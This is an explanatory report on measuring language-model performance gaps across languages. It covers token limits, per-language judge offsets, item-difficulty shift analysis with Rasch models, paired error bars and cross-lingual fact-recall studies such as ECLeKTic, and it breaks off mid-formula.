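Silfverström found that the Swedish sentences were within 0.2% of the length of the English ones, measured in characters. Viking, a model with a vocabulary built for Nordic languages, needed only about 5% more tokens for Swedish than for English.

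Suppose a test allows 2,000 tokens per reply, and a solution takes 500 tokens in English. At the median African ratio it takes 940 tokens, which still fits. In Amharic it takes 3,700, so the model runs out before it reaches the answer. The first MGSM reader would count this reply as wrong because the fixed word is missing, and the second would take whatever number the model had written last. Either way, a low Amharic score would be weak evidence of poor mathematical ability. A model that reasons in English even when the question is in Amharic would mostly avoid this problem, so a tight limit can also exaggerate how much worse the model does when it is made to reason in Amharic.

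The same applies to the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. According to *The African Language Tax*, the window holds as little as 11% as much text in N'Ko as in English. If a test uses long documents or puts several worked examples before each question, some of the material may not fit.

It is less clear whether more tokens make a model less accurate when the token limit is high enough. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on questions in 16 African languages and found that accuracy was lower where words split into more tokens. But languages whose words split into many tokens usually also have the least training text, which could lower accuracy by itself.

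In a test of ability, the simplest solution is to set the token limit so high that almost no reply reaches it, then report how many replies did in each language. An equal token limit makes sense if the test compares what users get for the same money, because providers usually charge by the token.

### Calibrating a model judge

Essays, advice and other open-ended replies have no answer key, so researchers often have a language model grade them. Some use a prompted judge, a general-purpose model told to give a mark, for example from 1 to 5. Others use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to give a reply a numerical score for quality.

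Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four prompted judges and four reward models the same requests and replies in 23 languages. Professionals had translated the text, so the scores should have been about equal. But the prompted judges' scores averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models gave their highest scores in Greek and their lowest in English, and they tended to give higher scores in languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81).

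Differences between the texts may explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues used the weaker of two replies to each request, and translators may have improved the clumsy English replies by tidying them up. That could explain why English came last, but it is unlikely to explain why Hindi scored higher than French in nearly every model.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges are more generous when they are less sure of a language. To measure uncertainty, they added up the improbability a model assigned to each token in a reply. They didn't average per token because replies in unfamiliar languages also have more tokens, so averaging would cancel out most of the difference. Languages with higher totals received higher marks when all the results were pooled (a correlation of 0.81). For single models and tasks, the correlation averaged only 0.38, and for one model it was clearly negative on reasoning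 tasks. Language still predicted the marks after the researchers allowed for uncertainty, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

Researchers usually check a judge by having it pick the better of two replies in the same language. This check can't detect whether the judge marks one language more generously than another, because adding half a point to every Hindi mark leaves the order of the Hindi replies unchanged. One reward model chose the better reply in 93% of safety-related pairs in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with a single pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although they were translations of each other. Across all the reward models and tasks, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

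The bias also appeared in two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, but neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. The judges in the study were also scoring general quality, which leaves more room for generous marking than checking whether a reply contains the same number as the answer key.

To correct the bias, one can estimate an offset for each language:

offset = judge's average mark in that language − judge's average mark over all languages

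Both averages must come from the same set of translated replies. The researcher then subtracts the offset from every mark in that language. For the prompted judges, the average over all languages was about 3.36, so the offset is +0.35 for Hindi and −0.11 for English. Suppose a new model's replies average 3.8 in Hindi and 3.6 in English. After the correction they average 3.45 and 3.71, and the model that seemed better in Hindi now seems better in English. (In practice, each judge needs its own offsets.)

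The offsets should not be calculated from the replies of the model under test. If its Hindi replies really are worse than its English ones, making their average scores equal would erase the difference the test is supposed to measure. The translated replies serve the same purpose here as anchor items in a test with fixed answers, and they need checking just as carefully.

Offsets reduced the average difference in acceptance between languages from 33.4 to 11.6 points for the reward models. Zhou and colleagues calculated and tested the offsets on the same marks, so the improvement on new texts may be smaller. An offset cannot correct differences in how widely a judge spreads its marks, and the spread was greatest in English. It also cannot help when a judge gives unusually high marks to one reply in Hindi and a different one in French. Such combinations of language and item accounted for 19%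 of the remaining variation, so it is still worth having native speakers grade a sample in each language.

### Settings to report

A published comparison between languages should state:

- the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort and the number of runs per item
- the version of the questions, such as MGSM or MGSM-Rev2, and any items that the researchers removed or reworded
- the full prompt in each language, including any worked examples
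- the reasoning language that the researchers requested, and how often the model used it
- the token limit, and how many replies in each language reached it
- the code of the answer reader, the forms of answer it accepts, and how many replies in each language it could not read
- for a model judge, its version, its instructions, its offset for each language and the texts from which the offsets come

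## Testing whether each question keeps its difficulty

A question may be harder in one language than in another even if the translation has no errors and the scoring works equally well in both. Psychometricians look for such questions by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), which usually requires hundreds or thousands of people. In a benchmark, the test-takers are language models, and every model can take the test in every language.

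Testing whether a question keeps its difficulty across languages requires results from many models. A single model, such as GPT-5, may solve a problem in English and fail it in French by chance. But if 60 of 100 models solve it in English and only 20 in French, although they do about equally well in both languages on the other problems, something about that problem has probably changed.

### The procedure

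1. Collect the answers. Give the same items to as many models as possible in each language and record each answer as right or wrong.
2. Estimate the difficulties. Fit a Rasch model to each language separately, which gives each item a difficulty and each model an ability, both in logits. Because only the difference between the two matters, the zero point of each language's scale is arbitrary.
3. Choose the anchor items, whose difficulty one assumes to be unchanged.
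4. Align the scales. Work out how much higher the anchors' average difficulty is in the target language than in English, and subtract that amount from every difficulty in the target language.
5. Compute each item's shift, which is its aligned difficulty in the target language minus its difficulty in English.
6. Test the shift. Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, divides it by its standard error, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For a single item, a result beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance.
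7. Correct for multiple tests. Among 187 items that had not shifted at all, about nine would still pass the usual 5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*th one with 5% × *k*/187, and flags every item up to the last one that falls below its limit. On average, at most about 5% of the flagged items should then be false alarms.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.3 logits in English and 1.9 in Swahili, and the anchors average −0.5 in English and 0.1 in Swahili. The item is 1.6 logits harder in Swahili, and subtracting the anchors' difference of 0.6 leaves a shift of 1.0. If both item difficulties have a standard error of 0.3, the shift has a standard error of 0.42. The shift is then 2.4 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.018. Whether this counts as DIF depends on the p-values of the other items. If the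 item's p-value is the 90th smallest, it is under its limit of 0.024 and the item counts as DIF, but if it is the tenth smallest, the limit is 0.003 and the p-value is too large.

Small shifts in difficulty are hard to detect without many models. With 100 models, an item's difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.2 logits, so a shift below about 0.55 logits can't reach significance even before the correction. The standard error is much larger for an item that nearly every model solves. If each of the 100 models has a 98% chance of solving it, the standard error is 0.7 logits.

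### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing in 102 models

In November 2026, Dhar and colleagues applied this procedure to 102 models on MGSM in all 11 languages and to 103 models on Global-MMLU in seven. The Global-MMLU sample had 400 questions per language across six subject areas. All the models were open-weight, followed instructions and had fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

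Before testing for DIF, they examined how well three properties of an item carry over from one language to another. The full formula adds two of these to the Rasch model:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Without guessing, a model one logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if *a* is 1 and 88% if *a* is 2. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right, which should be around 25% with four options. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

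Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by each property in each language. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings in two languages.

| Property | MGSM | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Which questions separate strong models from weak ones seems to depend heavily on the language. Noise is not the main reason for the low figure for discrimination. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into random halves and estimated discrimination on MGSM from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.61 within a language.

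In principle this could change how models rank, but the effect on MGSM was small. Dhar and colleagues took the half of the items that best separated models of middling ability in one language and used those items to rank models in another. The median correlation between this ranking and the one from that language's full test was 0.95. On Global-MMLU, the median correlation was 0.88 when they chose items by difficulty alone, 0.78 when they also used discrimination, and 0.73 when they added guessing. The models probably also differed widely in ability, which makes their order easier to preserve than that of ten closely matched models.

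The similar European languages somewhat inflate the agreement about difficulty. Dhar and colleagues tested for this by removing all the Indo-European languages. They were reassured when Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings at once, rose from 0.544 to 0.560 on MGSM. But W also rises when there are fewer rankings to compare. For unrelated rankings, it averages 1/11 with eleven languages and 1/5 with five. Converting their figures to average correlations between pairs of languages corrects for this, and the result is a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global-MMLU.

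### How many items shifted

Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test in each language against English. An average of 48.3% of the tested items had significant DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% by language, with Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest rate. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 1.14 logits.

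On Global-MMLU, 31.8% of the tested items had significant DIF and the average shift was 1.50 logits. Swahili raised both figures considerably:

| Language, compared with English | Tested items with DIF | Average shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

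These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the steadiest items. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of all MGSM items and about 24% of all Global-MMLU items would have DIF.

A shift of 1.14 logits changes a 50% chance of a right answer to 24% or 76%, depending on its direction. If the item became harder by the same amount, a 97% chance would fall only to 91%. Dhar and colleagues converted each item's shift separately into a change from a 50% chance, and found an average change of 22 percentage points over both benchmarks and 38 points among the items with DIF. The average of 22 is lower than the mean shifts would suggest because even a very large shift can't move a 50% chance by more than 50 points. For comparison, the scatter in the PISA reading test corresponds to a typical difference of about half a logit between two countries' versions of an item.

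Random error makes up part of these averages. They ignore the direction of each shift, so positive and negative errors don't cancel, and the average would be above zero even if no item had changed in difficulty. The problem is probably worse on Global-MMLU, which would explain why its shifts were larger but fewer of them were significant. In most of its combinations of language and subject, half of the items reproduced the models' full ranking perfectly. This could happen if nearly all the models answered the other half alike, and such items give little information about difficulty.

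The results for science are mixed. Difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in science and medicine (an average correlation of 0.59) than in the other subjects (0.49), and Dhar and colleagues describe science items as more stable. Yet their STEM category (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) had the highest rate of DIF (45.1%), while the humanities had the lowest (23.5%). The average shift was also larger in STEM, at 1.66 logits against 1.19.

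Both results can be true if STEM items differ more in difficulty. When one item is four logits harder than another, each can shift by a logit without the two changing places. The order of STEM items therefore carries over better between languages, but the size of the shifts matters more for comparing scores.

### Why an even shift leaves no trace

All of these results concern items that shifted relative to the anchors. They cannot reveal an even shift, in which translation makes every item harder by the same amount, and a short calculation shows why. Let θ be a model's ability in the target language, *b* an item's difficulty in English and *t* the difficulty that translation adds to every item. The log-odds of a right answer to the translated item are

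θ − (*b* + *t*) = (θ − *t*) − *b*

The left side describes items that became harder by *t*, and the right side describes a model whose ability is lower by *t* on items that kept their difficulty. Both give the same chance of a right answer for every model on every item, so collecting more answers does not help distinguish them. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that the same holds when items differ in discrimination. According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), given at least three items and very large groups, a common shift like this is the only thing left undetermined in such a statistical model.

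In this example, three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 logits in English, and a model has an ability of 1 logit. The table gives the model's chance of solving each item.

| Situation | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Translation makes all three items one logit harder | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| The items keep their difficulty, but the model's ability is one logit lower | 73% | 50% | 27% |
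| Translation makes only item 3 one logit harder | 88% | 73% | 27% |

If every item becomes harder by the same amount, the model's answers look the same as if it had lost ability. An uneven shift is detectable because item 3's difficulty changes relative to the other two, but we can't tell from the answers which items changed. Item 3 may have become one logit harder, or items 1 and 2 may have become one logit easier while the model's ability fell by one logit. If item 1 is the anchor, item 3 has DIF and the model's ability is unchanged, whereas if item 3 is the anchor, items 1 and 2 have DIF and the model is less able.

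Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from specific items and is not a language-wide effect. Their evidence shows that many items shifted unevenly, but it cannot rule out a language-wide effect, because aligning the scales removes any such effect before the test begins.

Some studies, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, assume from the start that each question is equally difficult in every language. Uneven shifts as large as those on MGSM would contradict this assumption for many individual questions, though they might partly cancel out in an average.

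An even shift in difficulty does not, however, affect comparisons of how much different models lose between languages. Suppose one model's measured ability is half a logit lower in Swahili than in English and another's is two logits lower. A Swahili test that is harder throughout would lower both by the same amount, so it can't explain the 1.5-logit difference between them. If the Rasch model fits reasonably well, we can therefore tell which language model loses more in Swahili without knowing how much either actually loses.

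### Choosing the anchors

Zeileis gives a real example of how much the result depends on the anchor. At the University of Innsbruck, 729 students took a 13-question mathematics exam in two groups, one after the other, and the groups had partly different questions on the same topics. With item 1 as the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. With item 10 as the anchor, only three did, even though the analysis used the same student answers.

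Item 10 was the better anchor because of its content, not the students' answers. Both groups had to solve three linear equations, with only the numbers changed, so there was little reason for its difficulty to differ between them. Zeileis also tried an automatic rule, which picked a different anchor but led to much the same conclusion.

Automatic rules also need assumptions. One rule that Wallin and Huang discuss chooses the alignment that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In a Rasch model, this sets the median shift to zero. If only item 3 of the three became one logit harder, the shifts are 0, 0 and 1, so the median is already 0 and the rule gives the correct alignment. If items 2 and 3 both became one logit harder, the median is 1. Setting it to zero makes those two items appear unchanged, item 1 appear easier than before, and the model appear less able.

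Such rules can fail when most items shift in difficulty in the same direction, which Wallin and Huang list as an open problem. This could well happen in translation into a low-resource language, because clumsy phrases and rare words probably make more items harder than easier.

Dhar and colleagues chose their anchors from the same answers that they then tested, which causes several problems. An item can keep its rank while its difficulty changes, as long as the other items change too. Very easy and very hard items also tend to keep their ranks because they have little room to move in one direction, and their difficulty is the hardest to estimate. Wallin and Huang warn that the usual error rates don't hold when the same data are used both to select the anchors and to test the other items. One could avoid this last problem by choosing the anchors with half of the models and testing with the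 rest.

Another approach is to add items that translation hardly changes, such as "17 × 24 = ?". But if a model calculates well and reads Swahili badly, every Swahili word problem will be harder for it relative to these items, and its poor reading will count as DIF. The choice of anchors therefore also determines whether "ability" means calculating alone or solving a problem stated in Swahili. No single choice is clearly right, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with several sets of anchors and report how much the results change, as Wallin and Huang advise.

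### How far the results carry over

The results come from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and Dhar and colleagues say that different items may be hard for larger ones. The strongest models of late 2026 could hardly be tested this way on MGSM, since they solve nearly all of it. A harder parallel test would help, but there would still be few models to test. With 30 models, a shift in an item's difficulty would have to be about one logit to be statistically significant, even under ideal conditions.

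The standard errors may also be too small. They are calculated as if the models were independent test-takers, but many open-weight models are modified versions of the same few base models and probably make similar mistakes. A hundred such models provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so some of the items that Dhar and colleagues flagged may be false positives.

A control comparison within one language would help to show how many. Budgell, Raju and Quartetti (1995), in *Analysis of Differential Item Functioning in Translated Assessment Instruments*, made one for a Canadian government aptitude test. They drew two samples of 1,000 English speakers and two of 1,000 French speakers. On 15 numerical items, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged seven in one English–French comparison and six in the other, and five were flagged in both. None of their four methods flagged any items when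 they compared the two English samples with each other or the two French samples with each other. Dhar and colleagues could do the same by splitting their models into two halves and testing for DIF between the halves in English. Ideally, they would run one trial with related models in different halves and another with related models in the same half.

#### The French results on MGSM

Question difficulty on MGSM correlated at only 0.19 between French and Telugu and 0.29 between French and Swahili, compared with 0.72 between German and Russian. Dhar and colleagues attribute the low correlations to distance between the languages. Known faults in MGSM could also have contributed, because a scoring program that misreads French number formats makes problems about large sums of money look hard in French.

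Readers can't tell from the paper whether this happened. Dhar and colleagues cite the original 2022 MGSM, not the corrected version by Peter and colleagues. They report running the tests with lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.10, which offers several forms of MGSM and more than one way of extracting answers, but they don't state which they used.

Dhar and colleagues also found that French had the second-lowest rate of DIF on Global-MMLU, where number formats hardly matter because the models choose among four options. This suggests that something specific to the French MGSM lowered its correlations. But the European languages still formed a group when they clustered the MGSM difficulties, and Telugu and Swahili were the most isolated, so low correlations with those two languages may have little to do with French. Repeating the analysis on the corrected questions, with a scoring program that accepts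 French numbers, would probably settle whether the French version lowered the correlations.

#### What to do with a flagged item

Serious translation faults can't explain most of the DIF on MGSM. Correcting the questions raised GPT-5's German score by six percentage points, or 15 problems. But Dhar and colleagues found DIF in at least 34% of the tested items, or about 64 problems, in every language. The number of faulty items is probably higher than 15, because a strong model can guess what a faulty question was meant to say, but it is unlikely to be four times as high.

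Many of the other items may be translated correctly but contain something small models haven't learned. If most small models haven't learned the Swahili word for "fence", a problem about fences will have DIF even in a perfect translation.

Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing items with DIF, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Retranslation makes sense if someone who knows the language finds a fault in the translation. Removing an item only because the models handle one of its words poorly would hide a real weakness in Swahili and understate the gap. An analyst can also keep such an item and estimate its difficulty separately in each language, as PISA's analysts do.

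### Difficulty inside the models

Another approach is to look for signs of difficulty in a model's internal activity before it answers. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, January 2026) did this with 3,975 problems from American mathematics competitions. Each problem came with a difficulty estimate based on how often people had solved it in English. GPT-5.1 translated the problems into 20 other languages.

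The team fed the problems to four open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, each producing a long list of numbers. For every layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts a problem's difficulty from the numbers the layer produces at the end of the prompt. They trained each probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on about 1,000 different problems, in that language and in the other 20.

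For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual difficulty rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 when training and testing used the same language, and 0.78 when the languages differed. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test problems to pick the best layer for each pair of languages.

Probes tested in the language they were trained on worked best near the end of the model, on average at about layer 30 of 32, while probes tested in other languages worked best at about layer 16. Using the late layer for other languages lowered the correlation by 0.18, but using an earlier layer for the same language lowered it by only 0.01. Civelli and colleagues infer that the models first form an estimate of difficulty that is largely independent of language, then make it more specific to the question's language.

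These high correlations are compatible with the average correlation of 0.50 between languages on MGSM because the two studies measured difficulty differently. Dhar and colleagues estimated it from whether models solved the items in each language. Civelli and colleagues used the same difficulty labels in all 21 languages, taken from people who had read the English originals. If the Telugu version of a problem became much harder, its label would not change, and a probe that detected the extra difficulty would lose accuracy. The high correlations show that these models can identify typically hard problems in many languages, perhaps partly from their topic or length, but they provide no evidence that the translated problems are equally hard to solve.

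For the same reason, the probes are a weak check on the translations. Civelli and colleagues argue that the probes would not have worked across languages if the translations had badly distorted the problems. The probes' success probably rules out widespread nonsense in the translations, but a missing "not" can change the answer to a competition problem while barely changing its topic, length or apparent difficulty.

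## Telling a real difference from noise and unstable answers

Even with sound questions and scoring, a model's scores in two languages can differ by chance. A different set of 250 problems would give somewhat different scores. So would another run on the same problems, because a language model picks its words partly at random. If a model answers less consistently in one language than in another, that can also cause a real gap.

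### Comparing the answers item by item

On a parallel question set, every item has a result in both languages. Suppose a model solves 225 of 250 problems in English (90.0%) and 212 in Swahili (84.8%), and the results match up like this:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 205 | 20 |
| Wrong in English | 7 | 18 |

The model got the same result in both languages on 223 problems, so the gap comes entirely from the other 27. It solved 20 of those only in English and 7 only in Swahili. If it were equally good in both languages, each of the 27 would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 7 would happen only about 2% of the time.

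An analysis that treats the scores as separate samples gives a weaker result. It combines the two standard errors (the typical sizes of the random errors) as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 3.0 points here. The gap of 5.2 points is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual limit of 1.96. A paired analysis also uses the correlation *r* between the results, which is 0.53 in this example:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2·*r*·SE₁·SE₂) = 2.1 points

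The same gap is now 2.5 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing two models on one test, and the arithmetic is the same for one model in two languages.

The correlation between answers to different versions of the same problem makes a difference more certain but an average over languages less certain. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated the standard error of an Anthropic model's average score on 2,500 MGSM questions (250 problems, each in ten languages). It was 0.86 points when he treated the questions as unrelated and 1.62 when he grouped the versions of each problem. The 2,500 answers therefore contained about as much information as 700 answers to unrelated questions. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do both the paired and the grouped calculations.

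Pairing helps little when a model gets nearly everything right in one language. GPT-5 missed only six of the original English problems in MGSM, so the paired standard error of its 17.6-point gap to French must be between 2.4 and 2.8 points, compared with 2.7 without pairing. After Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the scoring, GPT-5 missed one English problem and four French ones. The problems it missed in only one language therefore split either 3 to 0 or 4 to 1 between French and English. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 25% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second.

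### Why repeated runs do not replace more items

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random error. Prediction noise occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time, while data noise comes from which questions the test happens to include out of many equally suitable ones. Repeated runs reduce prediction noise but cannot reveal data noise, because they reuse the same questions.

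When we compare languages, much of the data noise comes from items that are harder in one language than in another, by amounts that vary from item to item. Dhar and colleagues found such differences in about half of the MGSM items they tested. A different set of 250 problems could therefore give a noticeably different gap, even for a model that always gives the same answer to the same problem.

Miller calculates how much repeating questions reduces the variance of a model's score in a simple case, where its chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. With one answer per question, a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Collecting two answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. Unlimited repetition would reduce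 it by two thirds, the same as asking three times as many questions once each.

Repetition helps more when combined with pairing. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or repetition. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. This works because the same problems tend to be hard for similar models. The benefit may be smaller when comparing one model in two languages, because translation changes how hard many items are.

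Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which some researchers do to try to remove prediction noise. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In a true-or-false version of his example, setting it to zero turns a question the model has a 60% chance of getting right into one it always gets right, and a question with a 40% chance into one it always gets wrong. The total variance stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeating the questions can't reduce it.

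### The best language minus the worst

Many papers summarise their results as the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst languages. Chance inflates this gap, because luck probably raised the highest score and lowered the lowest. This effect grows with the number of languages tested.

The main MultiLoKo results cover 31 languages, with 250 separate questions in each (half of the full set). Suppose a model's true accuracy were 34% in every language. Each score would have a standard error of 3.0 points, and 31 draws from a bell curve span 4.1 standard deviations on average. The best and worst languages would therefore differ by about 12 points on average by chance alone, and by more than 16 points about once in 20 such tests.

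Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 34.4%, had a gap of 34.8 points, so chance can't explain most of it. The 12 points expected from chance can't be subtracted directly, though, because independent sources of spread don't simply add up. The error that Hupkes and Bogoychev give for the average implies that the 31 scores had a standard deviation of about 8.1 points. Removing the random part leaves √(8.1² − 3.0²), or about 7.5 points, which corresponds to a typical range of about 31 points. Chance therefore probably added about four points to the gap. The rest includes differences in how hard the writers made their questions.

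Smaller gaps may be entirely noise. On the corrected MGSM, the gap between the best and worst of eleven languages was 1.2 to 2.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model with 99% accuracy in every language would show a range of about 2 points by chance if each language had separate questions, and somewhat less if the questions were shared. On the PISA items that Sapenov and Savelka gave to GPT-5.1, scores at high effort ranged from 90.4% to 100% over 43 languages. With 25 items and five answers to each, independent errors alone could produce a range of about 8 points, which is most of the 9.6 points observed.

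One way to avoid the inflation is to identify the best and worst languages on half of the items and measure the gap between them on the other half. Another is to report the standard deviation across languages after removing the variation due to chance. It is also common to test each language separately against English. *XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic puzzles in English and six other languages, marks only gaps larger than 1.96 standard errors. That threshold is sensible for a single comparison, but a table with many comparisons also needs a correction for multiple tests.

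### When a model prefers the same answer less firmly

A gap too large for chance may still come from unstable answers. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, by Piratla, Jain and colleagues at Google (October 2025), proposed that this instability is the main reason models recall facts less well in some languages, and a later revision kept that idea. A fact's source language is the one in which it was mainly recorded, and the target language is another one in which somebody asks about it. Response variance is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same question repeatedly.

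In the model from the revised version, each possible answer *k* has a score *z*, and the chance of giving that answer is

P(*k*) = exp(α·*z*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ exp(α·*z*<sub>i</sub>)

The sum runs over all possible answers. A large α means that the model nearly always gives the answer with the highest score, and a small α means that it often gives others. The model can do worse in the target language in two ways. The scores may be the same but α smaller, so the same answer is still the most likely but the model gives it less often. Or the scores may differ, so that another answer becomes the most likely. Piratla and colleagues call the first variance and the second bias.

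Suppose there are only two possible answers and a model gives the right one 95% of the time in the source language. That is 2.9 logits. If α is 41% as large in the target language, the log-odds fall to 1.2 logits and accuracy to 77%. Now let the model answer several times and take a majority vote:

| Answers per question | Source language | Target language, same preference but less firm | Target language, prefers the wrong answer |
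|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 77.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 86.6% | 35.2% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 26.7% |

With nine votes, the gap of 18 points shrinks to about 3.5. But if the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time in the target language, voting makes that answer win more often, and the gap grows from 55 points to 73. A vote therefore helps to tell the two causes apart. (With many possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority. It can win with 30% of the votes if no wrong answer gets as many.)

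A gap that closes with voting is still real, because someone who asks the question once in the target language has only a 77% chance of getting a right answer. The vote does show that the model can produce the answer in that language, so a developer might try to make its answers more consistent before adding more training text.

### ECLeKTic and the mixed-language MMLU

To test their account, Piratla and colleagues needed facts with a known source language. They used ECLeKTic, a test by other researchers at Google. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, built it as follows:

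1. They sampled 100 Wikipedia articles in each of 12 languages. Each article had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 languages.
2. Gemini wrote a question and an answer from the first ten sentences of each article.
3. Annotators dropped questions about general knowledge and added missing context. For instance, they changed "Survivor" in a Hebrew question to the Israeli adaptation of the show.
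4. A program translated the questions into the other 11 languages, and people checked the translations, using English as an intermediate language.

This left 384 questions, or 4,608 including the translations. The number per source language ranges from 16 in German to 64 in Hindi.

The test has two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source and target languages. The transfer score is the share of correct answers in the target language, counting only questions that the model got right in the source language.

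| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 1.6% to 8.7% | 17.2% to 40.3% |

Facts transferred better between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, though the latter was based on at most 16 questions. Naming the source language in the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success rate from 34.5% to 41.4%, and giving the article's title raised it to 47.4%. Including the source text raised it to 94.3%, so the model rarely failed because it misunderstood the question.

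The design assumes that if a language has no Wikipedia article on a topic, a model's training data contains little about it in that language. This is probably right on average, but some of the facts will appear in news reports or on other websites. A transfer score of 65% doesn't mean that the other 35% of the facts were unavailable in the target language, because the model may answer inconsistently in the source language too. If it had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, asking it twice in the same language would give a "transfer score" of 70%.

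Piratla and colleagues also used a version of MMLU that Chua and colleagues had made by translating answer options into randomly chosen languages. The original question is the source and the mixed-language version is the target. The test used about 2,000 items and five European languages. Questions rarely mix languages, so this test may have little bearing on ordinary questions in a single language.

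### What the experiments found

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model, collecting ten answers per question in each language. As they combined more of these answers, the results in the source and target languages became more alike on both ECLeKTic and a mixed-language version of MMLU. They estimated that the variance account fitted about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the mixed-language MMLU questions.

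In another experiment, the prompt contained the question and five translations, and the model had to give one answer that fitted all of them. The translations never used the script of the source language, to avoid giving away the source wording. The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic in the source and target languages.

| Model | Question alone: source, target | Gap in points | With five translations: source, target | Gap in points |
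|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9%, 49.0% | 10.9 | 57.6%, 54.5% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7%, 58.9% | 8.8 | 66.9%, 63.7% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.1%, 36.3% | 3.8 | 39.8%, 41.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6%, 58.6% | 6.0 | 65.9%, 62.5% | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 44.3%, 30.9% | 13.4 | 51.4%, 42.9% | 8.5 |

Accuracy in the target languages rose for all five models, by 12 points for DeepSeek. The October 2025 version of the paper also reports a test in which the model translated the question into a random language before answering. This raised GPT-5's overall success from 35.4% to 49.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.2% to 49.3%. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek gained less, partly because they did not follow the instruction properly.

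These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence for the variance account. Five translations give the model several spellings of a name, and it may recognise one of them. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 models, leaving names in their source-language form closed 60% to 70% of the gap. Translating a question before answering may also let a model use knowledge it could not have reached in the original language, however many times it answered.

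### Problems with the 90% estimate

For ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings in each language and measured the distance between the averages. The 90% estimate is the share of questions for which this distance was smaller with ten answers than with one.

But the distance would usually shrink even if the model preferred different answers in the two languages. If each average comes from *k* answers, then

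expected squared distance = D² + (*v*<sub>source</sub> + *v*<sub>target</sub>) / *k*

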